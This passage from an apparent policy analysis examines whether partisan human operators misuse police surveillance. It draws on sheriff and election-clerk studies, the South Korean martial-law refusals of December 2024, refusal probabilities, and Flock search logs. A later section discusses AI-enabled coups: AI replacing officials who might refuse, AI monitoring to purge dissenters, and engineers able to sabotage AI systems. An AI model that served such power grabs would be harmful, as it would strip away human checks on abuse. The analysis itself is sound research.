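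Another limitation is that nearly all the detainer data come from Barack Obama's presidency. For 2017 and 2018, Thompson could check only which sheriffs had signed cooperation agreements with ICE and which had adopted "sanctuary" policies. Republicans who had barely won seemed somewhat more likely to take the stricter line, but the estimates were too imprecise to be sure. The lawsuits by sheriffs in New York and Maryland over cooperation agreements came years later, so Republican and Democratic sheriffs may no longer act as much alike as they did in 2015.

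### Routine work and politically charged work

The differences may also be small because most police work gives officers little chance to help their side. Ba and colleagues point out that an officer who stops a car seldom knows how the driver votes. The officer therefore could not easily favour an ally, but could still act on party views indirectly, for example by going after the crimes that fellow partisans worry about most.

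Election officials are a useful comparison because their work directly affects their own party. In much of the United States, voters elect a local clerk on a party ticket to register voters, choose polling places and handle postal ballots. A clerk could put polling places where the other party's voters will struggle to reach them, or purge the rolls more aggressively in some areas. *How Partisan Is Local Election Administration?* (Ferrer, Geyn and Thompson, 2024) covers 5,880 elections for these posts in 1,313 counties between 1998 and 2018. Using the same close-election method as the sheriff study, it estimates that clerks gave their party an advantage of less than 0.4 percentage points in the presidential vote.

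Ferrer and colleagues also found no sign that fear of losing office kept the clerks fair. Clerks who no longer faced re-election or who had won by a landslide did not noticeably help their party either. The researchers suggest that clerks of both parties largely agree on how to run an election, as sheriffs did on detainers, and that a clerk's choices may not shift many votes.

That last suggestion matters because a clerk could try to cheat and fail. The study measured election results, so it would miss any attempt that did not affect them. It also could not rule out effects small enough to matter only in a very close race, or a few clerks who cheated badly among hundreds who did not. An average over many counties, though good evidence about the typical clerk, is poor evidence about any particular office. By contrast, research that Ferrer and colleagues cite found that a party's control of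 election committees in Ukraine raised its vote by a few percentage points.

American election officials seem to respond differently when a voter discloses a party. Ba and colleagues report this result from a field experiment, published by Porter and Rogowski in 2018, in which voters asked election offices for information. Providing it was a minor service that nobody was likely to audit, and the official could see which side the voter was on.

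A camera analyst who searches for the organisers of a climate blockade or a farmers' protest knows whose side the search will hurt. An officer watching traffic usually does not know this, so the reassuring results from patrol work may not carry over to people who run an identification system.

Surveys of sheriffs by Emily Farris and Mirya Holman also provide some evidence about politically charged tasks. Sheriffs' ideology correlated with whether they said their offices checked immigration status, enforced mask rules during the COVID-19 pandemic, or enforced gun laws. The sheriffs were reporting on their own offices, so some may have described them as tougher or more defiant than they were.

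In *Partisan Law Enforcement and Extremist Violence*, an undated draft, Rosenzweig tested for a more serious consequence, whether violent extremists attack more often when a sheriff from their own side might go easy on them. Rosenzweig combined data on the sheriff elections with a database of political violence from 2007 to 2018 and found no significant effect of the sheriff's party on either right-wing or left-wing attacks.

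Extremist attacks are rare, however. The data contain only 67, of which 55 were by the right. That is about 0.014 right-wing attacks per county per year over 4,044 county-years. Rosenzweig ran an extra test to rule out any effect as large as a quarter of a standard deviation, a common measure of spread. With events this rare, that is at least 0.029 attacks per county per year, or twice the average rate. If a sheriff's election doubled right-wing violence, the increase could therefore have gone undetected. Violence is also only indirectly related to the decisions sheriffs control, since a sheriff could ignore an armed group's illegal weapons for years without an attack following.

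Fear of losing votes might restrain a sheriff who wants to help an ally. To examine this, Rosenzweig's draft separates sheriffs who had won by at least ten points from those who had won more narrowly. Some of the calculations suggested that party mattered more where the sheriff had little to fear from voters, but the results were inconsistent. It is still a reasonable guess that voters restrain sheriffs in this way, but most camera analysts never face voters.

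Politically charged work does not by itself lead operators with different politics to act differently. Immigration detainers were among the most divisive issues in American politics, yet sheriffs of both parties handled them alike. Operators' politics seem to matter most when they disagree about the issue, can tell which side a person is on, and are making decisions too small to attract attention.

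### What a new leader can change

Studies that compare officers under the same chief may miss the chief's influence. Chen (2025), in *Political Party Affiliation of Leaders and Traffic Stop Policing*, used North Carolina's sheriff elections of 2010, 2014 and 2018 to compare counties where a Republican replaced a Democrat to counties that elected a Democrat again.

In the year after the election, the share of stopped drivers who were Black rose by 3.8 percentage points in the counties that had switched, relative to the others. This was an increase of about one-sixth from the earlier share of 24%. City police in the same counties, who answer to appointed chiefs, showed no such change, so the mix of drivers on the roads probably had not shifted. Neither the number of crashes nor the share of stops that turned up contraband changed significantly.

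The change happened in two ways. Deputies who had worked for the previous sheriff began to stop a larger share of Black drivers, 3.7 points more than their counterparts in the other counties. Chen found that many deputies changed moderately, rather than a few changing drastically. The new sheriffs also reshuffled their patrols. The share of stops made by existing deputies fell by about a third, and the deputies who came in were 4.2 points more likely to stop Black drivers than those who had left. A leader can thus change what a unit does partly by changing its staff, but establishing whether the leader chose the new staff for loyalty takes a separate inquiry.

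Most of the increase came from routine stops for speeding and other moving violations. The Republican sheriffs also shifted effort towards investigative stops, where officers may use a broken taillight as a reason to look for drugs, but that shift accounted for only about an eighth of the increase. An assessor who read the new sheriff's stated priorities would have missed most of the change.

These results rest on few cases, since only 15 of the 62 county elections in the main sample brought a switch from a Democrat to a Republican. When Chen limited the sample to elections won with less than 60% of the vote, the estimated increase was still 3.1 points but no longer statistically significant. About 60% of the stop records name only the county, so the study cannot rule out that deputies began to patrol different neighbourhoods. There were too few switches from a Republican to a Democrat to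 see whether the pattern reversed.

The effect also seems to have been short-lived. Three years after the election, the difference between the two groups of counties was no longer distinguishable from the pre-election difference, though the estimates by then were imprecise. Sheriffs may have grown more careful as the next election approached, or drivers may have adapted.

The way the decisions are made may explain why the sheriff's party affected traffic stops but not detainers. A detainer is a written request, ICE knows whether the sheriff complied, and the sheriff can set one policy for all of them. Traffic stops involve thousands of small decisions by deputies who have to guess what the new sheriff wants. Face searches are more like traffic stops, unless the department requires someone to approve each one.

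A leader may not need formal authority over operators to influence them. *Inflammatory Political Campaigns and Racial Bias in Policing* (Grosjean, Masera and Yousaf, 2023) examines traffic stops around Donald Trump's rallies in the 2015–16 campaign. According to Ba and colleagues' summary, police became more likely to stop Black drivers after a rally. Trump was then a candidate and could not give a county's officers orders, so they seem to have responded to his message or to the mood it created. But the study concerns the race of the drivers stopped and does not show that officers meant to help a campaign.

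Donahue's Florida data show a slower change in the same direction. According to the American Sociological Association, both Republican and Democratic White officers grew more biased between 2012 and 2020, apparently because the same officers changed rather than because new ones joined. During those years, the Black Lives Matter movement rose and Trump was elected. Donahue thinks that national political narratives can influence public servants without any change in policy, but many other things also changed in those eight years. If he is right, comparing the parties understates the influence of politics, because it leaves out any effect that politics had on both groups.

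Signals from leaders can influence operators of any party. A mayor who denounces the farmers' blockade or the climate protesters on television may affect which alerts the analysts open the next morning. The mayor will not have ordered an improper search or left any instruction for an investigator to find.

### How the job changes the people who do it

Recruiting operators from across the political spectrum may not avoid these problems, because the work itself could change their politics. Goncalves and Tuttle found that police work seems to have this effect. They traced 14,491 people who took Florida's police certification exam between 2013 and 2019, and compared those who passed at the first attempt with those who failed.

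Passing raised the chance of being a registered Republican by 1.6 percentage points. But many who failed passed later, and some who passed never joined a force, so passing raised the chance of working as a police officer by only about 30 points. Dividing 1.6 by about 0.3 gives an estimated effect of 5.4 points from doing the job. On that estimate, the job accounts for about 40% of the gap in Republican registration between Florida officers and other registered voters, and the rest comes from who chooses to join.

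The people who passed were already more Republican than those who failed, 41% compared with 28%, and might have become more Republican anyway. But the two groups' party registrations had followed similar trends before the exam. In Columbus, Ohio, applicants who barely passed an entry test were also about four percentage points more likely to vote in later Republican primaries than those who barely failed.

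The effect was larger for recruits whose new colleagues were more Republican, which suggests that people adapt to those around them. But colleagues cannot be the whole explanation, because firefighters in Florida also lean Republican, and becoming a firefighter had no detectable effect on registration.

An effect of 5.4 points means roughly one recruit in twenty changes registration because of the job, so a mixed intake will not quickly become uniform. But an assessor who relies on what operators believed when they were hired will gradually become misinformed. Registration may also fail to reflect more important changes, such as a growing sense of who deserves suspicion.

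### What to measure in a given unit

An assessor should start by asking whether the operators want the specific outcome that misuse would bring about. It is much more useful to ask whether the analysts would like to see the organisers of the climate blockade followed, and whether they would like the same for the farmers, than to ask whether they are Republicans. Union statements, internal grievances and anonymous surveys can help answer these questions, although people who would misuse a system have good reason not to admit it in a survey. The assessor should therefore use the answers to choose which decisions to examine, not to judge the unit.

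The best decisions to examine are numerous, leave the operator real discretion, and involve people whose side the operator can see. For the camera unit, the assessor could take alerts about people from both blockades who were wanted for the same offence, and count how many each analyst followed up and how many each closed. The assessor should compare analysts who work the same shifts and have similar queues, for the same reason that the Chicago study was more persuasive than the Dallas one.

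The assessor should also work out in advance the smallest difference the data could reveal. Suppose analysts follow up 36% of alerts about climate protesters and 30% of alerts about farmers. With 100 alerts about each group, chance alone would often produce a six-point gap. With 1,000 about each, chance would be unlikely to produce a gap that large if the alerts were independent. In practice they are not, because a handful of analysts handle many alerts each, so the unit would need still more data. A small unit may never generate enough. Its assessor should then report that there are too few records to tell whether analysts treat the groups differently, rather than that the analysts are fair.

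Comparing analysts with one another will not reveal a preference they all share. The assessor also needs an outside reference, such as a unit in another city that handles the same kinds of case, or a written standard for when an alert deserves a response. A unit that follows up one group's alerts far more often than the standard allows shows a preference, even if its Democrats and Republicans do so equally.

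The assessor should also compare how operators act in the months before and after a new chief arrives, or after a mayor or minister publicly attacks a group, and should track the operators who stayed separately from those who joined. A shift among those who stayed suggests that they are responding to the new leader. If the shift comes from newcomers, the assessor should find out who picked them and how. The North Carolina effect appeared within a year and was hard to detect by the third, so an assessor who reviews operators only every five years could miss a similar one.

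The assessor should also check what work the unit was doing when the records were made. If it spent the past two years looking for stolen cars, its analysts had little occasion to favour anyone, and a clean record is weak evidence of how they would treat a request to follow the mayor's rival.

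## Estimate how likely a refusal is and whether it would stop anything

An operator who would like to see a rival followed may still refuse to run the search, and anyone who needs many operators risks a refusal from each of them. This is the strongest argument for relying on human operators. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) observe in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators need soldiers to use force, civil servants to run the government and workers to keep the economy going, which spreads power through society. The French judge Étienne de La Boétie had already argued in the 16th century that a tyrant would fall if people merely stopped serving him.

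Human operators can be a safeguard even if most of them aren't brave. A mayor who wants a rival watched around the clock might need twenty officers working in shifts, and only one of them has to call a newspaper. An assessor who counts on that one officer has to estimate how likely a refusal is, and whether it would stop the surveillance or just make the mayor ask someone else.

### Seoul, December 2024

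At about 10:27 p.m. on 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on television. Yoon, a conservative, faced an opposition majority in the National Assembly and accused it of making the country ungovernable. The constitution lets the Assembly demand an end to martial law, but lawmakers had to meet and vote to do so.

The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office the following April, found that he had tried to prevent this. According to the ruling, as translated in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025), he ordered commanders to "break down the doors and drag out the people inside" before lawmakers reached a quorum. His defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, told the counterintelligence commander to locate 14 people for possible arrest, including the Assembly's speaker and party leaders.

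Most of the people who received orders that night carried them out. According to ICONnect, a constitutional law blog, about 1,900 police officers blocked the way into the Assembly, and more than 200 soldiers arrived around midnight. Some lawmakers climbed over the walls. Staff at the Seoul police command centre argued about whether they had to follow the martial law decree, which banned political activity. According to testimony reported in Asia Business Daily's *On Martial Law Day, Police Blocked National Assembly*, a deputy chief who had passed the bar exam said the decree had legal effect in an emergency. The commissioner then told officers by radio to follow it.

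Fewer officials refused, stalled, or did only part of what they were told. The table is based mainly on Won's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (2025) and, for the brigade commander, on The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025).

| Official | Order | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Col. Kim Moon-sang, who controlled Seoul's airspace | Let troop helicopters in | Refused three times because the crews gave no clear purpose |
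| Col. Yoon Bi-na and six colleagues, counterintelligence lawyers | Support the seizure of the election commission's servers | All seven objected |
| Lt. Col. Ryu Ga-young, an army corps's legal director | Help set up a joint command room with the police | Advised that the order was illegal, and the corps sent no troops |
| Hong Jang-won, deputy head of the intelligence service | Help to arrest politicians | Did not do so |
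| Cho Ji-ho, national police chief | Send police to the Assembly, arrest lawmakers | Sent the police but made no arrests |
| Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade | Take troops to the Assembly | Went, but withheld live ammunition and told troops to avoid civilians |

Kwak Jong-keun, who led the special forces, also followed only part of his orders. He sent troops to the Assembly but says he refused to have them drag anyone out. Kwak explains in BNN Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024) that he thought the order was clearly illegal and expected the troops to face legal consequences if they obeyed.

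Just after 1 a.m., all 190 lawmakers present voted to end martial law, and the troops withdrew soon afterwards. The Constitutional Court said the quick vote was possible only because of "public resistance and the passive execution of duties by the military and police".

The airspace refusals are the easiest to time, but accounts of the delay differ. Won and The Diplomat put it at 40 minutes or more. In *On the day martial law was declared*, Kang and Kim (2026) use a radio transcript to report that the helicopters waited in the air for only 12 minutes, until 11:11 p.m. The delay was 25 minutes if counted from the first refusal, which Won puts at 10:46. Even 12 minutes may have mattered, because the helicopters went back for more soldiers, and that second group landed at 1:14 a.m., about 12 minutes after the vote. Without the hold, they might have arrived while lawmakers were voting, though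 the soldiers already there had not prevented the vote.

### Who counts as having refused

Colonel Cho Sung-hyun became the best-known refuser. His commander had ordered him to remove lawmakers, but he told follow-up units to wait at Seogang Bridge instead of crossing to the Assembly. The defence ministry gave him a medal in September 2025. However, *Special prosecutor indicts ex-Capital Defense Command brigade chief* (Yu, June 2026) reported evidence that Cho had first passed the order on, telling soldiers to leave their guns, take their batons and clear the building. He did not tell them to stand by until about 1 a.m.

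According to Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*, an earlier special prosecutor did not charge Cho, judging that he had responded passively or refused. In August, another special prosecutor charged him with playing an important part in an insurrection. Prosecutors charged Hong, the intelligence official, at the same time, as 정 (2026) reported in the Korean-language *‘체포 지시 폭로’ 홍장원·‘서강대교 회군’ 조성현*. Cho's lawyers say he thought the deployment was an unannounced counter-terrorism drill and held the troops back on purpose.

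Carrying out only part of an order has not been a defence so far. The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026) reports that a Seoul court sentenced five commanders to between 9 and 18 years in prison, and Kwak received the shortest term. Yoon received a life sentence in February 2026 and has appealed. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* explains that the court that sentenced him also acquitted two officials because prosecutors had not proved that they knew of and agreed to his unconstitutional aim.

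These sentences should make officers more willing to refuse an illegal order at the outset. But they may also give officers who have already sent troops less reason to call them back, if those officers expect to be prosecuted either way.

The episode probably overstates how often a camera analyst would refuse. Yoon gave his order on live television, so everyone knew what was happening, and a crowd stood in the soldiers' way. Cho testified that he was puzzled to see citizens he was supposed to protect trying to stop his troops (Asia News Network, *Court adds extra hearing to impeached South Korean President Yoon’s trial*). An analyst who is sent a photograph and asked for the past month's sightings sees no crowd. People also retell the story of December 2024 because the attempt failed. When everyone complies, there are no refusers to write about, and sometimes nobody learns that anything happened.

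### The chance that at least one person refuses

The many-hands argument can be written as a formula. Suppose a plan needs n operators, and each would refuse with probability p, whatever the others do. All of them comply with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If the probability p that an operator refuses is 0.05, the chance that at least one refuses is 99% for a plan that needs 100 operators, but only 23% for a plan that needs five.

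The weak point is the assumption that operators decide independently. Suppose that in 80% of units hardly anyone would refuse, so p is 0.001, and in the other 20% p is 0.246. The average is still 0.05 (0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.246), but the results are very different.

| Operators needed | At least one refuses, if independent | At least one refuses, if correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 16% |
| 20 | 64% | 22% |
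| 100 | 99% | 28% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 71% |

Of the 28% in the third row, 20 points come from the chance of getting a unit that is inclined to refuse. The other 80% of units add only about 8 points, even with 100 people in each. When the same chief picks everyone, adding staff therefore helps much less than it seems to.

Nobody has measured p for political searches of a camera network, and 5% is only an illustration. There is better evidence that people in the same unit tend to refuse or comply together. All seven counterintelligence lawyers objected on the night of martial law. Bizhankook, a Korean business news site, describes the resistance of Defense Counterintelligence Command staff as bordering on insubordination, but reports that Defense Intelligence Command staff failed to confront unjust orders.

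People also copy each other. In a standard version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the 1960s, 14 of 40 participants refused to go on to the strongest electric shock. When two actors posing as fellow participants refused first, 36 of 40 refused. An analyst is probably more likely to turn down an improper request after seeing a colleague do so, and less likely after seeing everyone go along.

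### When one refusal is enough

A refusal stops the act only at a veto point, a step that cannot go ahead without the consent of a particular person or body. Kim Moon-sang held a veto point for as long as the helicopters needed his clearance. The counterintelligence lawyers did not hold one, and soldiers entered the election commission's headquarters that night, took the phones of staff on duty and recorded the computer systems.

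A few refusals may change nothing if others can do the job. In July 1942, the commander of a German police battalion in Józefów, Poland, offered to excuse men who did not feel up to shooting Jewish civilians. Christopher Browning recounts in *Ordinary Men* (1992) that about a dozen of some 500 accepted at once and others dropped out during the day. The rest still killed about 1,500 people.

A camera search is very easy to reassign. If one of five analysts refuses, the chief can ask another, so refusals stop the search only if all five refuse. The probability of that is p^n, rather than 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is the probability that at least one refuses. If p is 0.05 and the analysts decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is about one in three million. Even if p were 0.5, all five would refuse only about 3% of the time.

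Correlation between operators helps when stopping a job requires several people to refuse, although it did harm in the earlier calculation. With the two kinds of unit described above, all five analysts refuse only about once in 5,500 cases, but that is nearly 600 times as likely as under independence. If a job would collapse when 20 out of 100 people refused, independent operators would stop it less than once in a million attempts, and correlated ones about 18% of the time. A shared professional ethic, such as the lawyers seem to have had, therefore helps most where staff are interchangeable. At a veto point, it matters more that the person with the veto has a different background from everyone else.

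A delay can be enough if someone uses the time. The hold on the helicopters mattered because lawmakers were on their way to the chamber. At about 2:13 a.m., after the Assembly had voted, the defence minister asked Kwak whether troops could be redeployed, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Yonghyun Asked, "Can Troops Be Redeployed?"* By then, redeploying them would have achieved much less. An analyst who stalls a search for an hour achieves nothing unless someone outside the unit learns of it during that hour.

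An assessor can go back to the list of decision points, mark each step where no one else could replace the person who carries it out, and write down who controls that step. Many police camera systems probably have no such step between the request and the result.

### How leaders get units that will not refuse

A leader who expects refusals can change the staff before giving the order. Mai Hassan's *Regime Threats and State Solutions* (2020) shows how Kenyan presidents did this by choosing where to post local administrators. Those with ties to the area they governed were good at winning people over but reluctant to use force against them. Where a president wanted coercion, he preferred loyal officers without such ties, and he could move them again before they formed any.

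Loyalty can come from career pressure as well as belief. In *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations* (2020), Adam Scharpf and Christian Gläßel studied all 4,287 army officers who served in Argentina under the repression of 1975 to 1983. Officers who had done badly at the military academy had poor prospects of promotion and risked discharge, so they were more likely to join the secret police, which offered a way to rescue their careers. An officer like this may have no strong wish to see dissidents disappear, but he complies because he has too much to lose by refusing. Asking AI operators about their political goals would not identify those who would comply for this reason.

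South Korean prosecutors say something similar happened before martial law. They have charged Yeo In-hyung, the counterintelligence commander, with having subordinates list senior officers who had connections with the opposition of the time, and using the list to hold back their careers, according to Asia Business Daily's *Special Prosecutor Files Additional Charges Against Yeo Inhyeong Over Military ‘Blacklist’*. A court has yet to decide the charge. Financial News (2026) reports that prosecutors also accuse Yeo of keeping generals who opposed martial law from promotion, and say an official in the president's office supplied material for the list in September 2024. Yeo declined to answer their questions about it. Personal ties mattered too. According to The Korea Times' *PM Han overlooked as defense minister bypasses him on martial law declaration* (2024), the defence minister had been a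 year or more ahead of Yoon at the same high school, and he bypassed the prime minister on the declaration.

If the charges are true, the preparation was not thorough enough, since so many officers balked. The presidential security service, a unit with a narrower job, proved more dependable. Weeks after his impeachment, Yoon used it to resist arrest, and it turned investigators away at their first attempt. The Supreme Court has upheld a seven-year sentence against him, partly for resisting arrest (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*).

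Under Yoon's liberal successor, Lee Jae Myung, the defence minister also replaced most of the military's top commanders, and the government began investigating officials who had cooperated with martial law, Michigan Public (2025) reports. There are good reasons to remove officers who helped in an insurrection, but replacing so many commanders also lets a government pick people who owe their posts to it, and the next president to give an unlawful order may come from Lee's side.

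Ordinary police departments do this on a smaller scale, often lawfully. In North Carolina, new sheriffs quickly changed which deputies made traffic stops, and in Florida, working as police moved some recruits' politics closer to their colleagues'. A police chief can change the makeup of a six-person camera unit with two transfers. Transfers leave personnel records even where searches leave none, so an assessor can check whether anyone who refused a request was later moved out of the unit.

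### Fewer people, and better-watched ones

AI reduces the number of people a misuser needs. The mayor no longer needs twenty officers if one analyst can use AI to find every place where cameras recorded the rival. If each person independently has a 5% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses falls from 64% to 5%.

Davidson and colleagues argue that sufficiently advanced AI would let a head of state replace soldiers and officials with systems loyal to one person, who would no longer need human supporters for a coup. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, describes how an army could reach that point gradually. Some air forces already plan to have one crewed aircraft direct several autonomous drones, which would replace pilots who could have questioned an order or hesitated. If software then takes over the coordination of the drones, and later of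 whole groups of them, an unlawful order passes through fewer and fewer people. Torges stresses that the risk grows with every person removed, well before an army is fully automated.

Developers can train AI models to refuse unlawful requests, but a hundred copies of one model would tend to give the same answer, so adding copies would do little to raise the chance that at least one refuses.

The United Arab Emirates plans to have AI agents take over half of federal government operations within two years, and Russia's digital development minister has said AI could replace half of the country's officials (Gunitsky 2026, *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*). These are announcements, and governments often miss such targets.

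AI can also lower p by making refusal dangerous. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that civil servants can resist abuses of power because politicians cannot fully see what they think or do. An official can lose a file, stall, or leak to a reporter without anyone knowing who did it. Software that combines records from many systems makes this harder and lets leaders identify and punish officials they consider disloyal.

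Even a fairly inaccurate system could do this. Suppose an agency has 10,000 officials, of whom 500 would refuse an unlawful order. Software flags 80% of those 500 and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. If the agency dismisses everyone flagged, it loses 400 potential refusers and 950 people who would have complied. Of the 8,650 who remain, only 100 would refuse, so p has fallen from 5% to about 1.2%. If a plan needs 100 of them, the chance that at least one will refuse falls from 99% to 69%. If automation has also cut the number needed to five, the chance is 6%. The calculation leaves out officials who stay and become more cautious.

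The 950 mistakes are a drawback, however. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an April 2026 article in the Journal of Democracy, points out that any such system needs a threshold. A government that sets it low punishes loyal people and creates resentment, while one that sets it high misses real opponents. China's experience suggests that officials may also resist. Its Zero Trust system cross-checked more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored. Zero Trust looked for corruption, but the same officials would have had at least as much reason to resist a system that looked for disloyalty.

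Gunitsky, who wrote a Foreign Affairs article with the security expert Bruce Schneier, doubts that automation will serve autocrats well. AI systems need engineers to maintain and retrain them, and a ruler cannot tell whether they do this honestly. The engineers could delay an alert by a few hours or make a recognition system fail on a crucial day. Gunitsky and Schneier call such engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman imperial guard that came to choose emperors. Many autocracies also rent their AI from abroad and could lose access to it. In June 2026, a US export-control order barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut them off for everyone until the government lifted the order on 30 June.

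Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI’s Last-Mile Problem*, adds that surveillance alone does not enforce anything, because someone still has to make the arrest, and that person can shirk or defect.

These are good reasons to think that autocrats will be less secure than they hope, but they are less reassuring for the people under surveillance. The Praetorian Guard restrained emperors mainly to sell the throne, and an engineer with similar power might use it to help a rival or make money, or might not use it. There are also few engineers, so the formula gives a low chance that any of them will refuse, and regimes court them. Russia, for example, exempted IT workers from mobilisation in 2022 and subsidised their mortgages. Gunitsky also assumes that AI systems will keep needing human engineers, though he mentions a prominent AI researcher who expects that they soon won't.

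For a city police department, the engineers probably work for the company that supplies the cameras. An assessor hoping they would notice and object should find out whether they can see individual searches and whether their contract lets them tell anyone outside the department.

### Refusals that obstruct an elected government

Officials who can stop an unlawful order can also stop a lawful one. The ICE officers who overrode release recommendations under President Obama were resisting an elected government's policy, as are the sheriffs who want to keep working with ICE against their states' wishes. Yoon also complained of obstruction, because the opposition had brought 22 impeachment motions against his officials and cut his budget. The Constitutional Court said his view that this amounted to paralysis deserved political respect, but that he had to respond by constitutional means.

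Even people who admire the refusers see the danger of disobedience. Won calls them "hidden heroes" but writes that it is "not even desirable" for lower-level officials to question the orders they normally get. Torges explains that armies demand obedience because units would otherwise work at cross-purposes.

By the refusal formula, if 100 officials each have a 1% chance of wrongly blocking a lawful order, and any one of them can stop it, someone will block it 63% of the time. With five officials, the figure is 5%. Giving every operator a veto would therefore make governing nearly impossible, while giving one to only a handful would block far fewer lawful orders.

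The question an official has to judge matters as much as the number of officials. Ryu, the corps lawyer, concluded that martial law itself was unconstitutional, while the deputy police chief in Seoul, who also had legal training, told colleagues that the decree was binding. Ryu turned out to be right, but a system that depends on operators to settle constitutional questions in the middle of the night will often go wrong. Kim Moon-sang only asked what the helicopters were for, which a commander on a lawful mission could have answered in a minute.

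A camera analyst could apply a similar rule and refuse any search that lacks a case number, whoever the target is. An elected government with a real investigation loses almost nothing, because it can supply the number. A chief who wants to follow a rival has to drop the request or invent a case, and inventing a case is a second offence that leaves evidence. The rule does not help if the analyst will knowingly accept a false number, so someone else must be able to check the number.

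Refusing openly is also fairer to the government than stalling. A minister can challenge a stated refusal in court, and a judge can order the official to comply. When an official silently delays, nobody can tell whether the reason is principle, confusion or fear, as when two special prosecutors reached opposite conclusions about Colonel Cho. But officials stall because it is safer for them, and the spread of AI monitoring gives them more reason to fear retaliation. South Korean legislators have proposed bills that would let public servants, including soldiers, disobey unlawful orders. Such a law would help most if it also protected officials who refuse in good faith but turn out to be wrong, since few people will refuse openly if a mistake about the law could end their career.

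## Make operators log their searches and state their reasons

Anyone who wants to check an analyst's case numbers needs an audit trail, a record of who searched for what, when, and for what stated reason. Police forces and their suppliers often cite these logs when critics raise the risk of misuse. Their argument has some merit, since logs helped end dozens of police careers in 2026.

Most of the evidence comes from American licence-plate readers, chiefly those of the company Flock Safety. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, explains that Flock's roadside cameras photograph every passing car. The system stores the plate, colour, make and model, with the time and place, in a database that police can search without a warrant. About three-quarters of Flock's police customers share their data nationally, according to the ACLU of Oregon, a civil liberties group, so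 an officer in a small town can search cameras across the country. Tech Times UK's *A Cop Searched 19,000 Flock Cameras Across 1,558 Cities* (2026) reports that the network has more than 120,000 cameras.

### From the search to the punishment

A log deters misuse only if five things happen in turn, and people do four of them.

| Step | Who usually does it | What happens if everyone shares the goal |
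|---|---|---|
| Record the search | The software | It still works, unless the officer borrows a login |
| Give a reason | The officer who searches | The officer enters something vague or false |
| Read the log | A supervisor in the same department | The supervisor doesn't look, or sees nothing wrong |
| Investigate | The department, or state police if it asks them | Nobody opens a case |
| Punish | The chief, or a prosecutor if a law applies | The chief decides that no one broke a rule |

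Reading the log is the step that matters most. A sceptical supervisor can question a vague reason and catch a false one, but a supervisor who wants the climate protesters followed will accept even an entry that admits the real reason, so the two later steps never begin.

The last step can also fail because of a gap in the law. *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech* (Lartey, 2026) describes a San Jose officer who searched for a woman who had accused his cousin of domestic violence, then told the cousin where she had been. The department fired him, but prosecutors did not charge him, at least partly because California's laws on unauthorised searches don't cover plate-reader data. In Georgia, misusing such data is a crime, and police there have arrested many officers for it.

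Legislators and governors are now tightening the rules on the earlier steps. Missouri's governor, a Republican who calls the cameras an "incredibly effective crime-fighting tool", issued an order in September 2026 that requires officers to state a legitimate purpose. It also requires agencies to audit their own searches every month. He wants lawmakers to make the order a statute with serious penalties.

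### What officers enter as a reason

Officers seem to expect that nobody will read the reasons they enter. Alajaji and Maass (2026), in *The High Crime of “LMAO”*, analysed Flock search logs for EFF, which had obtained them through public records requests. On 7 May 2025, an officer in the Goshen police department searched data from 82,413 cameras and gave the reason "idk" ("I don't know"). Staff in Barberton, Ohio, entered "LOL" for numerous searches over more than two years, according to Carscoops' *Cops Used ‘LMAO,’ ‘Idk’ And Keyboard Gibberish To Justify License Plate Searches* (2026). Others hit random keys, and one wrote, "robbery I don't remember the case number leave me alone". Tech Times UK reports that EFF also found more than 6,300 searches by over 30 agencies with the reason "TBD".

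A joke in the reason box doesn't prove that the search was improper. Several departments told EFF that their searches with joke reasons were legitimate. Some blamed the jokes on frustration with the software, which is believable when an officer is chasing a stolen car. Jokes are also a tiny share of the total, since an earlier EFF collection alone held more than 12 million searches.

Vague entries are far more common and do more damage. The Institute for Justice, a law firm suing Norfolk, Virginia, over its cameras, obtained two years of the city's search records through the lawsuit. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (Institute for Justice, 2026) reports that three entries, "cj", "stolen" and "inv", accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la", and nobody noticed. A reviewer would have had nothing to check the "inv" entries against.

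In late 2025, Flock began to replace the text box with a list of preset reasons. The company argues that this makes audit records simpler and more accurate. Preset categories are easier to count, and an auditor can quickly see if an officer picks "other" nine times in ten. TechSpot's *Records show police justified Flock license plate searches* (2026) reports that many officers do pick "other". But an officer who picks "stolen vehicle" to look up an ex-wife no longer leaves a written explanation that an investigator could disprove. EFF called the change a loss for transparency. Flock's competitor Axon asks for both an offence category and a written reason, and lets agencies make a case number compulsory.

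The software can also discourage honest entries. According to HaveIBeenFlocked's *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data*, when Flock's system rejects a search because of the reason given, it does not log the attempt, so the officer can choose another reason and try again. HaveIBeenFlocked campaigns against the company, but if its account is right, an auditor cannot tell from the log that an officer repeated a rejected search with an acceptable reason, which would be some of the best evidence an auditor could have.

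### Stalking and other private uses

Logs have worked best against officers who used the cameras for personal reasons. Lartey writes that the Washington Post had found more than 50 cases of unauthorised searches by August 2026, many involving men spying on wives, girlfriends or exes. In Georgia, a new self-audit tool from Flock alerts departments to unusual-looking searches. Croft (2026) reports in *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool* that the resulting audits led to internal investigations and, in some cases, criminal charges. Savannah's police department fired six employees, and the city's mayor, Van Johnson, said, "The safeguards worked."

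Johnson has a point, because without a log nobody could have proved much. An officer who follows an ex-wife in a patrol car leaves far less evidence than a logged search does. The prospect of arrest probably also deters others, although no study has measured by how much.

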